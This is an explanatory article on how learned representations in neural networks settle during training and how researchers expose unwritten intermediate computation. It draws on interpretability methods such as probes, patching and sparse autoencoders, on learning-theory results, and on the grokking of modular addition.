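# How Learned Representations in Neural Networks Become Fixed, and How Hidden Computation Is Exposed

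## What can become fixed in a neural network, and when

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many rounds of multiplication and addition, with simple non-linear steps in between. Training adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, and a large language model such as Anthropic's Claude has billions of them. For each input, the network also computes a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, cites Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic, who compare the weights to the instructions of a compiled program and the activations to its variables.

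A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes something about its input, for example that a sentence is in French or that a number is even. A new network starts with random weights, so its early representations carry little meaning and training changes them quickly. Much later in training, many of them hardly change. During training, the network may also learn multi-step procedures that it runs without writing out the steps. Anyone who calls a representation "fixed" has to say what has stopped changing and over what period.

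### How a language model works and learns

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, took apart mathematically. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after ℓ layers the vector at a given position is

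x_ℓ = x_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_ℓ

where x_0 is the token's original vector and Δ_i is whatever layer i added. This running sum is the residual stream. It is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones, and anything a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it again. After the last layer a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token with a high score. One such run is a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again.

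Training uses the same forward pass on text whose continuation the trainers already have. A number called the loss, L, measures how badly the model predicted the true next token. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight w, and gradient descent moves every weight a small distance downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η setting the size of the step. Nobody writes the procedures that come out of this. In the words of Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models "learn their own strategies to solve problems".

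To study how a network learns, researchers save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each. Eleven cover the first 512 steps, and the rest come every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, by which point the model has been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

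### Four things that can settle

Something has settled when further training, or further layers, no longer change it much. At least four different things in a network can do so:

- the behaviour, meaning the outputs the model gives on some task;
- the algorithm, the series of operations by which it arrives at those outputs;
- the components, the particular attention heads and MLPs that carry out the operations;
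- the directions in activation space along which the network encodes each property.

These do not always occur together in practice. Tigges and colleagues gave the Pythia models sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary. They measured the behaviour as the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. In Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million weights, they found a three-step algorithm. One group of attention heads detects the repeated name, a second group passes that information on, and a third group uses it to copy the other name to the output, helped by heads that suppress the repeated name.

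After the model learned the task, its performance stayed roughly level, but the heads performing the task changed. Head 6 in layer 4 began copying after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. On another task, which requires a war's end year to come after its start year, the main head that supplies "the next value up" lost that function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 began to perform more of it.

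Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with its parts by scoring each of its three steps across the checkpoints. The score was the damage from disabling the heads that ought to perform a step, divided by the damage from disabling everything that could feed into that step. Scores were above 70% for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50% for the others, with no dramatic shift when individual heads changed roles. So the behaviour and the algorithm had settled while the components were still changing. However, scores of 50% or 70% leave room for other computation alongside the named algorithm. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were simple enough for very small models and that all the models came from one family.

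Conversely, a network's behaviour on its training examples can settle while its internal computation keeps changing. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier work that, in small transformers trained from scratch on symbolic reasoning problems, a circuit that memorises answers gradually gives way to one that generalises. This can happen long after accuracy on the training examples has reached its maximum, so testing only those examples would not reveal the change.

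Directions are the least fixed of the four. If one layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix W_O and a later layer reads from it through a matrix W_I, what the later layer receives depends on the product W_I W_O. If we apply a rotation matrix R to the whole stream and adjust every matrix that touches it to match, the product becomes W_I Rᵀ R W_O, which is still W_I W_O because Rᵀ R is the identity. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes, though they leave aside a normalisation step that real transformers include. Two networks could therefore have the same behaviour, the same algorithm and the same role for every head, and still encode "French" along different directions. The argument shows only that this is possible, and how far directions drift during training has to be measured. But a detector built for one checkpoint can fail on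 the next even if the model has lost nothing.

### Training steps, layers and tokens

Representations can also become fixed over different timescales. During training, the weights change, and researchers compare checkpoints to see what has settled. Within one forward pass, the weights stay the same but the activations change from layer to layer, so researchers ask at which layer the residual stream already contains the eventual output. To find out, they use lenses, which are methods that translate an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The longest timescale at run time is a conversation, in which the model processes token after token and may or may not keep representing the same thing in the same way.

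A model's weights do not ordinarily change during inference, which means running a trained model. A claim that a representation becomes fixed during inference can therefore only be about how it changes across layers or tokens. In a standard language model, attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so the activations at a token never change once the model has computed them. Over a conversation, only the representations the model computes at each new position can settle or drift.

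*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) shows two of these scales, depth and training time, in a single chart. The study trained a classifier to read the correct digit of an arithmetic answer from the residual stream at layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, and repeated this across a series of training checkpoints. Saying that the digit can be read by layer 9 therefore means little without specifying the checkpoint.

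### Stored answers and computed answers

Internalised computation is a computation of several steps that a model carries out inside its forward passes without writing any of them down. Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 6 and it prints 102 with no working. It may have worked out 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42 and added them, in which case 60 and 42 are unwritten steps, results that the model computed and used but never output. Or it may have stored the answer during training and recalled it, much as it would recall that Paris is the capital of France. The output is 102 either way, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

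A model could easily store every product of a two-digit number and a digit from 1 to 9, because there are only 810. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) makes the same point about one of its tasks, saying that a model could learn the algorithm, but one with billions of weights could just as well memorise what it needs. The number of possible inputs rules out a lookup table by itself only for much larger problems. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, so a model that reliably multiplied such pairs without writing out intermediate steps would have to be computing something.

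A model that computes an answer may not use the method taught in school. The same paper reports that two language models confidently gave the correct first digit of a long multiplication, although the digit is not apparent from the problem. It considers a learned multiplication algorithm an unlikely explanation, because models probably cannot multiply long numbers in general without breaking the problem into steps. A rough estimate of the product's size could be enough to get the first digit. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a middle ground between recall and a general algorithm, in which language models solve mathematics with a "bag of heuristics". For 17 × 6, one rule might put the answer between 95 and 110 and another might make it end in 2, which together leave only 102 without carrying out the multiplication. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives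 evidence that three mid-sized models add more systematically, by representing numbers along a helix and manipulating that shape. A single model may even rely on recall for some questions and computation for others, since Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identified features in the residual stream that govern the balance between reasoning and recall.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define the phenomenon formally. Given an input x, a model π with weights θ first produces a hidden trace of internal states h_1 to h_L, and then an answer a that depends on both:

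h_1…h_L ~ π_θ( · | x),  a ~ π_θ( · | x, h_1…h_L)

Explicit reasoning, or chain of thought, uses written sentences in place of the hidden states. Some experiments start with a model that writes out its steps and train it to stop writing them, so the experimenters know what the steps used to be. The formula also fits a model that recalls a stored answer, because every forward pass has internal states. Researchers have to examine those states to find out whether one of them encodes 42 and whether the answer depends on it.

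### Reading activations and changing them

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable property. If d is the direction for "French" and h is the activation vector, the dot product h · d is large on French text and small on other text. Features rarely correspond to single neurons (units of an MLP). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis that a network holds more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

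A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, is an auxiliary network that researchers train to separate these overlapping features. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, it turns an activation h into a much longer list z in which few entries are active, and then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = b + Dz. Training minimises

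‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Ω(z)

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises an insufficiently sparse list. Each column of D is then a candidate feature. A low loss does not prove that the model itself uses these columns. One concept can split over several of them, or a specialised column can carry part of a broader property, so an inactive entry is no proof that the information is absent. For *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a feature is scientifically useful only once a causal test backs up its interpretation.

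A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. Someone could record a model's activations on thousands of multiplications and train a probe to output the partial product, such as 42 (7 × 6) for 17 × 6. If the probe succeeds on multiplications it has not seen, the information is present in some form. This does not show that the model performed an unwritten step, for two reasons. A powerful probe may read 7 and 6 from the activations and multiply them itself, so Kendiukhov recommends control tasks that measure how much the probe could learn on its own. And even if the probe only reads out the 42, later layers may not use it. A probe only observes the forward pass, and the model would print 102 whether or not any later layer used the 42.

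In an intervention, researchers change part of the forward pass and measure the effect on the output. Ablation removes a component or direction, by setting it to zero or to an uninformative value, and shows what the model can no longer do without it. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a model does multiply by partial products, and researchers have found the activation that holds the partial product for the units. They run the model on 17 × 8, where that partial product is 7 × 8 = 56, and copy the activation into a run on 17 × 6. If the model uses it, the output should change from 102 to 60 + 56 = 116. Since 116 is not the answer to either problem, we would not expect a model that looks up stored answers to produce it.

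Patching many connections at once can also test whether a small part of a network is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on one task. Such a part is called a circuit. Tigges and colleagues replaced the activations on all connections outside a candidate circuit with activations from a misleading sentence. They kept the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the model's performance, searching only among circuits with at most 5% of the model's connections.

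Interventions can also mislead. When an edit goes through a sparse autoencoder, replacing h with its reconstruction also discards whatever the reconstruction missed, and the effect of that loss can be mistaken for an effect of the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change, h′ = h + D(z′ − z), which leaves the rest of the activation alone. They also describe a failure that Makelov and co-workers worked out. A patched direction can combine two parts, one that correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output, and one that can drive the output but is normally inactive. The patch carries a signal from the first part to the second and changes the answer through a route the model did not use before the intervention. Ablation tends to have the opposite problem, missing roles that components do play. If two components can do the same job, removing one may change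 nothing even though the model was relying on it, so an ablation without effect is weak evidence that the model did not use the component. The head changes in Pythia-160m suggest that such substitutes are not rare.

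## Theory: why gradient descent settles on stable representations

Theorists studying why training settles start with networks far simpler than a language model. In a linear network, which has no non-linear steps between its layers, they can solve the equations of gradient descent and calculate the strength of each learned pattern at every moment. Nobody can do this for most other networks, so theorists instead ask what a layer must look like once training no longer changes it.

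### Learning one pattern at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two weight matrices, y = W₂W₁x, trained with squared error loss. A single matrix can compute anything this network can, but the network learns quite differently. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into independent patterns. Each pattern links one direction among the inputs to one direction among the outputs, and its size s measures the strength of the link. In data about living things, the largest pattern might separate animals from plants, and a smaller one might separate birds from fish.

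Let a be the strength with which W₁ passes a pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength with which W₂ passes it on to the output. Gradient descent changes them by

da/dt = b(s − ab)/τ,  db/dt = a(s − ab)/τ

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each layer changes in proportion to the other layer's strength, because improving W₁ achieves little while W₂ transmits almost nothing. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab, which is the pattern's strength in the whole network, follows

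du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

Growth is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and dies away as u approaches s.

Suppose τ = 1 and two patterns with final strengths s = 4 and s = 1 both start at strength u₀ = 0.01. A pattern reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀). That gives ln(399)/8, or about 0.75, for the larger pattern and ln(99)/2, or about 2.3, for the smaller one. When the larger pattern is half learned, the smaller has reached only 0.04. The larger is 99% complete by about t = 1.3 and the smaller by about t = 4.6, and after that each hardly changes.

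The two steps separate completely when the starting value is smaller. With u₀ = 0.000001, which Saxe and colleagues used in their simulations, our larger pattern is 99% complete by about t = 2.5, while the smaller one stays below 1% of its final strength until about t = 4.6. Between those times the loss barely changes because the network is near a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but some direction still leads downhill. Every minimum of this network's loss is a global minimum, so training eventually escapes each plateau. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has finished learning.

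The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a small learning rate, and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with one another. Simulations that started from small random weights still followed it closely. A non-linear network on the same task did too, though Saxe and colleagues thought this agreement would probably depend on the problem.

Of the four things that can settle, the solution explains behaviour. The network learns its input-output map piece by piece, largest first. The solution does not determine which hidden direction carries which pattern. That depends on an arbitrary rotation in the starting weights, and under the special starting conditions each pattern keeps its direction throughout training.

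### Plateaus in other architectures

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the argument to networks with convolutions and attention. It treats a layer as a sum over units, each of which can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its lowest possible loss. Adding a second unit with the same incoming weights, and splitting the outgoing weight between the two, leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero. The narrow network's best solution is therefore also a stationary point of the wide one, typically a saddle. Units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the wide network learns as if it were narrow.

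Random starting weights are never exactly identical, so something has to keep the network close to such a state. In two-layer linear networks, the data keep it there because large patterns grow faster than small ones across all the units at once. In simplified attention without the usual softmax step, the starting weights keep it there. The simplest equation for this kind of growth is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, then at t = 99 the first has reached 1 and the second is still below 0.04. In the same way, one attention head grows large while the others are still small, and the next head grows only after another plateau.

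This difference in mechanism leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding neurons to a linear network has little effect on its plateaus, whereas adding heads to the simplified attention model shortens its plateaus, because with more random starts the leading heads are closer together. Making all the patterns equally large removes every plateau but the first in a linear network, but only shortens the plateaus in the attention model. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus in both.

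The theory is partly about components, since it gives the number of units in use at each stage. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the saddles they constructed are the only ones, so a plateau in a real training run may not mean that the network is using a solution some smaller network could express. They also expect that tanh networks do not generally go through this sequence.

### The Canonical Representation Hypothesis

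Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, started from the end of training. Consider a layer that multiplies its incoming activations h_a by a weight matrix W to give h_b = W h_a. On each side of W, three matrices describe the layer:

- H = E[hhᵀ], the directions along which the activations vary across the training examples;
- G = E[ggᵀ], where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations (with its sign reversed), the directions to which the loss is sensitive;
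- Z, which is WᵀW on the incoming side and WWᵀ on the outgoing side, the directions that the weights amplify.

According to the Canonical Representation Hypothesis, training leads to H ∝ G, H ∝ Z and G ∝ Z on each side of W, giving six relations in total. In a layer that satisfies all six, activations vary only along directions that affect the loss, and the weights only rotate and rescale their inputs.

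The explanation is a balance between noise and weight decay, a standard addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Ziyin and colleagues calculated how H changes in one training step on the outgoing side. Once H has stopped changing on average,

z(E[ghᵀ] + E[hgᵀ]) + ηz² E[ggᵀ] − 2γ E[hhᵀ] = 0

where z is the average squared length of the incoming activations, η the learning rate and γ the strength of weight decay. The first term is ordinary learning. The second comes from noise: each step uses only a few examples, whose gradients differ, and the resulting jitter spreads the activations out along the directions where gradients are large. The third is weight decay, which pulls the activations back in. At a minimum of the loss, the learning term takes the same shape as WWᵀ. If the weights have also stopped changing on average, the spreading and the shrinking have to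 cancel, which makes H proportional to G.

The derivation allows any loss function and almost any architecture around the layer. It assumes that the lengths of activations and gradients stay near their averages, and that the representation has already stopped changing. The theorem therefore describes how a settled layer is arranged, but doesn't show whether training reaches that state. Ziyin and colleagues point out that the conditions for all six relations are hard to meet together, because they imply that the weight updates no longer fluctuate. In ordinary training on small batches, the updates keep fluctuating, which they consider a main reason why the relations fail, especially in early layers.

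Ziyin and colleagues measured alignment as the correlation between the entries of two matrices, with 1 meaning exactly proportional. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, alignment in the last layers passed 0.7 quite early in training and kept improving. In small fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved the alignment, as the theory predicts. With weak decay, only some of the relations held strongly. The closest test to a language model used a six-layer transformer with 100 million weights, trained on web text. At the outputs of its attention heads, H and G were clearly more aligned than random matrices of similar rank, which had an alignment of about 0.14.

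When some relations fail, the theory predicts that the matrices become powers of one another. In the transformer, the variance of activations along a direction grew roughly as the cube of the gradient variance in the first layer, as the square in the second, and in proportion to it after that. Doubling the gradient variance therefore went with about eight times the activation variance in the first layer, four times in the second, and twice in later layers. Different layers of the same network can follow different power relations.

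If all six relations in the hypothesis hold exactly, H is proportional to a projection, meaning that the activations vary equally along every direction the layer keeps and not at all along the rest. This determines the subspace the layer uses but doesn't single out any axis within it, so the direction for a single concept could still move within that subspace.

### Neural collapse

Image classifiers gave the earliest and clearest example of this kind of order. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes how the last layer of these classifiers changes during training. The activations for images of the same class moved towards their average. The class averages became equally long and equally far apart in angle, and the weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's average. The network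 then in effect picks the class whose average is nearest to the image's activations.

For C classes, the largest angle that all pairs can share has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). Three class averages end up 120° apart around their common centre, and ten end up about 96° apart. As with the Canonical Representation Hypothesis, this determines only the relative geometry, so the whole arrangement could be rotated in any way.

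Ziyin and colleagues proved that neural collapse is a special case of their hypothesis. Their proof applies to a classifier that fits its training examples perfectly and whose output errors are uncorrelated, with equal variance in all directions. The last hidden layer of such a classifier shows neural collapse if and only if it satisfies the six relations. The proof does not explain how a network reaches either state.

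van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, offer a rough account of the movement itself. They follow just two inputs, treat the layers before and after the representation as arbitrary smooth functions, and assume that the two representations are close together. From very small starting weights, the final distance between them satisfies

‖Δh‖² = √(τ_y/τ_h) · ‖Δx‖ · ‖Δy‖

where Δx and Δy are the differences between the two inputs and between their correct outputs, and τ_h and τ_y set how fast the earlier and later layers learn. If both inputs need the same output, Δy is zero and the representations merge. With larger starting weights, the final distance also depends on where the two representations began. After the researchers fitted two constants, the theory matched networks with several architectures trained on two data points, and it still resembled the paths of two tracked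 examples in a network learning handwritten digits.

Neural collapse happens after the network has stopped making errors on its training examples, so it is another case of internal change continuing after behaviour on those examples has settled. Language models do not meet its usual conditions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists these conditions, including that the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions in the layer, and that training continues after the error reaches zero. In a language model, every token in the vocabulary is a class, so there are often tens of thousands of classes. The same words can also have several correct continuations, so the training error cannot reach zero.

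### How concept directions come to align

Many interpretability tools depend on a network encoding a feature along roughly the same direction in different contexts, which the theories discussed so far do not cover. For example, a probe trained to detect squares among red shapes is useful for blue shapes only if the direction for "square" is roughly the same in both. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) work out how this agreement develops during training.

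The model has two concepts, shape and colour, with two values each. Let u_red be the average activation for red squares minus that for red circles, and u_blue the same difference for blue shapes. The alignment α is the cosine of the angle between them, so α = 1 means that shape has the same direction for both colours. Under mild assumptions, a shape probe trained on red examples and tested on blue ones has an error of about Φ(−‖u_blue‖α/2σ), where σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ‖u_blue‖ is four times σ, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 raises the error from about 2% to 16%.

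What lowers α is a component that depends on the combination of shape and colour, for example one that separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. If ν is the strength of this component divided by the strength of the pure shape component, then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). In a linear network with one hidden layer, the final alignment depends only on this ratio in the inputs, ν_x, and in the training targets, ν_y:

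α_∞ = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

α ends at 0.5 if the product ν_x ν_y is 1/9, and at 1 if the targets contain no combined component, as with ordinary labels for shape and colour.

Before settling, α can rise above its final value. Each component grows exponentially early in training, and when the data support the shape component more strongly, it pulls far ahead and α approaches 1. The shape component's growth then slows and the combined component catches up, which brings α back down. With smaller starting weights, α gets closer to 1 and stays there longer, and each tenfold reduction in starting scale adds about the same amount of time. Yang and colleagues call this state metastable because it can look permanent on any fixed training schedule when it is not. Even at the end, only the angle settles, since both components continue to strengthen slowly.

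All this assumes two concepts, highly symmetrical data, and a final layer that is always optimal for the current representation. In a deeper linear network, the geometry of the last hidden layer ends up closer to that of the targets. Small convolutional networks trained on images of coloured shapes matched the main predictions, with smaller starting weights giving a higher peak alignment and deeper networks a higher final one. With ReLU, a common non-linearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, the final alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and even perfect targets no longer guarantee α = 1.

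For very wide networks, Yang and colleagues also proved that ReLU cannot strengthen alignment and generally weakens it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, using 18 bilingual concepts such as English to Spanish. Alignment improved for all 18 when they removed the non-linearity from the MLP just before the measured activations. Probe accuracy on new examples improved or stayed the same for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point. The experiment supports the claim about non-linearities, but it used a model that had finished training, so it can't show whether concept directions in language models overshoot and fall back.

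### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, compares whole solutions. Its central idea is degeneracy, meaning that there are many ways to change a network's weights without changing what it computes. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned this into a number for one particular solution. Take a minimum of the loss and measure the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, and leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor,

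V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a low value means a highly degenerate solution. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so dividing ε by 10,000 also divides the volume by 10,000. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same change divides the volume by only 10, because when either weight is near zero, the other can vary freely.

If the loss around a solution is bowl-shaped in all d weights, λ is d/2. In simple cases, each independent direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers λ by a half. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a network with 18 weights that compresses six features into two hidden dimensions. One solution arranges five features as a pentagon and drops the sixth, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. Another represents all six as a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss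 of 0.04819. The hexagon's λ is half of 17, so it has one free direction, the rotation of the whole figure. The pentagon has three more because the weights for the dropped feature can also move without changing the loss.

Which solution is better depends on the amount of data. In Bayesian statistics, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, the region around a solution is more probable when its free energy F is lower. For n training examples and average loss L, this is approximately

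F ≈ nL + λ log n

The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the degeneracy term grows only with log n. Ignoring smaller terms, the formula gives the pentagon the lower free energy up to about 450 examples, and the hexagon beyond that. More data therefore favours a more complex, more accurate solution over a simpler, less accurate one. When two solutions fit the training data about equally well, the difference in their free energy is mainly (λ_a − λ_b) log n, which favours the more degenerate one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this comparison to delayed generalisation, where a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted the training examples.

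Strictly speaking, the formula describes an ideal learner as it receives more data. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, so it could stay near a solution that ranks lower under the formula. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the ideal learner's shift between solutions as a guide to what training may do, and looks for similar shifts by estimating λ at successive transformer checkpoints.

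To estimate λ, researchers move the weights randomly around a trained solution and measure how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means a low λ. In ResNet-18, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on new images, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. The estimate therefore differed even between solutions with the same training loss.

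The theory comes closest to explaining why a network settles on one algorithm rather than another, though λ alone does not identify the algorithm. By design, λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change in how the weights are described, so it cannot be used to detect a change of directions that leaves the computation the same. At a degenerate solution, the weights can also change without affecting the output. This might be how attention heads in Pythia-160m could change roles while performance stayed level, but the theory does not establish it.

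### From simplified networks to large transformers

No theorem extends these results to a model like Claude. van Rossem and Saxe note that there is no precise mathematical connection between the learning dynamics of linear and non-linear networks, however similar their loss curves look. The saddles that Zhang and colleagues describe exist in deep networks, but their analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks. They do not know which layers of a transformer would start using new units as its solutions become more complex, or whether whole layers might come into use instead, which the residual stream makes possible. Ziyin and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to fully connected layers.

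Real training runs are also finite, whereas a network reaches the final alignment in Yang and colleagues' theory only after unlimited training. Their results on metastability make this a serious difficulty, because a direction that holds steady over the last third of a run might be at its limit or on a long plateau. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. Under the update rule, smaller steps alone make the weights change less, so stable weights in the last few checkpoints are partly a product of the learning rate schedule.

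The theories also explain little about internalised computation. They deal with patterns, classes and concepts that a network can read from its input or attach to its output. None predicts when a transformer will learn to compute 42 as an unwritten step in computing 102, or whether that step, once learned, will keep the same form for the rest of training.

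## Small networks whose learned algorithm can be read in full

Some networks are so small, and their tasks so simple, that researchers can work out the learned algorithm from the weights and then check when each part of it appeared during training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

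### Addition as rotation

The network learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training examples) and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training question correctly, but its accuracy on the test questions stayed low. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

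The finished network treats numbers as angles. Adding modulo 113 is like turning a dial twice, since a full turn brings the dial back to where it started. For a frequency k, let w_k = 2πk/113. The network then performs three operations:

1. The embedding matrix, which gives each token its vector, turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, w_k(a + b). If x and y are the angles for a and b, the identities they use are cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
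3. The output matrices compute cos(w_k(a + b − c)) for every candidate answer c and add up the results for several k. The sum is the logit of c.

Modulo 7, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Take 3 + 5, where the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. For k = 1, each unit is a turn of 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 3 has the cosine and sine (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 has (−0.22, −0.97). The identities turn these into about (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of 1 on the circle. The score of each candidate c is the sum of cos(2πk(3 + 5 − c)/7) over k = 1, 2 and 3:

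| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the wrong answers 0 and 2 would each score 0.62, and the right answer would score 1. Adding the other frequencies lowers the wrong answers' scores. The real network relied on only five of its 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number after it about −2. The values of cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) are the intermediate steps that this network computes but does not write out.

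Several tests support this reading. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the MLP activations, two for each frequency, and the formulas accounted for more than 90% of the variation along each. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting all the others lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. However, about 15% of the neurons did not closely follow a single-frequency formula. Four more runs from other random starts produced the same algorithm with different frequencies.

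### How the circuit grew before test accuracy rose

After finding the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for them earlier in training. Restricted loss is calculated using only the waves in a + b at those five frequencies in the logits, so it falls when the general circuit starts to work. Excluded loss is calculated on the training questions with the five frequencies removed. It stays low while the network can answer those questions from memory, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies.

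The two measures divide the run into three phases:

- In memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high.
- In circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved.
- In cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed the memorised answers and test loss suddenly dropped.

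The general circuit was therefore growing for about 8,000 epochs before it had a noticeable effect on accuracy. In all five runs, memorisation was over by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The measures depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found only in the finished network, so they could not have predicted those times. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.

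Later experiments add detail to the middle phase. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) followed addition modulo 31 in five runs and found that the circuit became concentrated during the delay, together with the general computation, rather than in a later phase. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on the same task. Over 7,500 updates, the training loss varied by less than 8% in each of 20 runs, while accuracy on new questions rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a fresh output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training questions. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new questions more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did, so the hidden layer supported the right answers while the network was still giving wrong ones. Their optimiser takes steps of fixed length even when the gradient is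 tiny, which keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat. Ordinary training might show less of this effect.

### Why weight decay can favour the general circuit

Memorisation already gives the network perfect training accuracy, so it is not obvious why training goes any further. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the full quantity that training minimises,

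L + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where L is the usual loss, ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits lower L further by making the answers more confident. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which the second term penalises. Training therefore shifts weight towards whichever circuit gets the largest logits from the smallest weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

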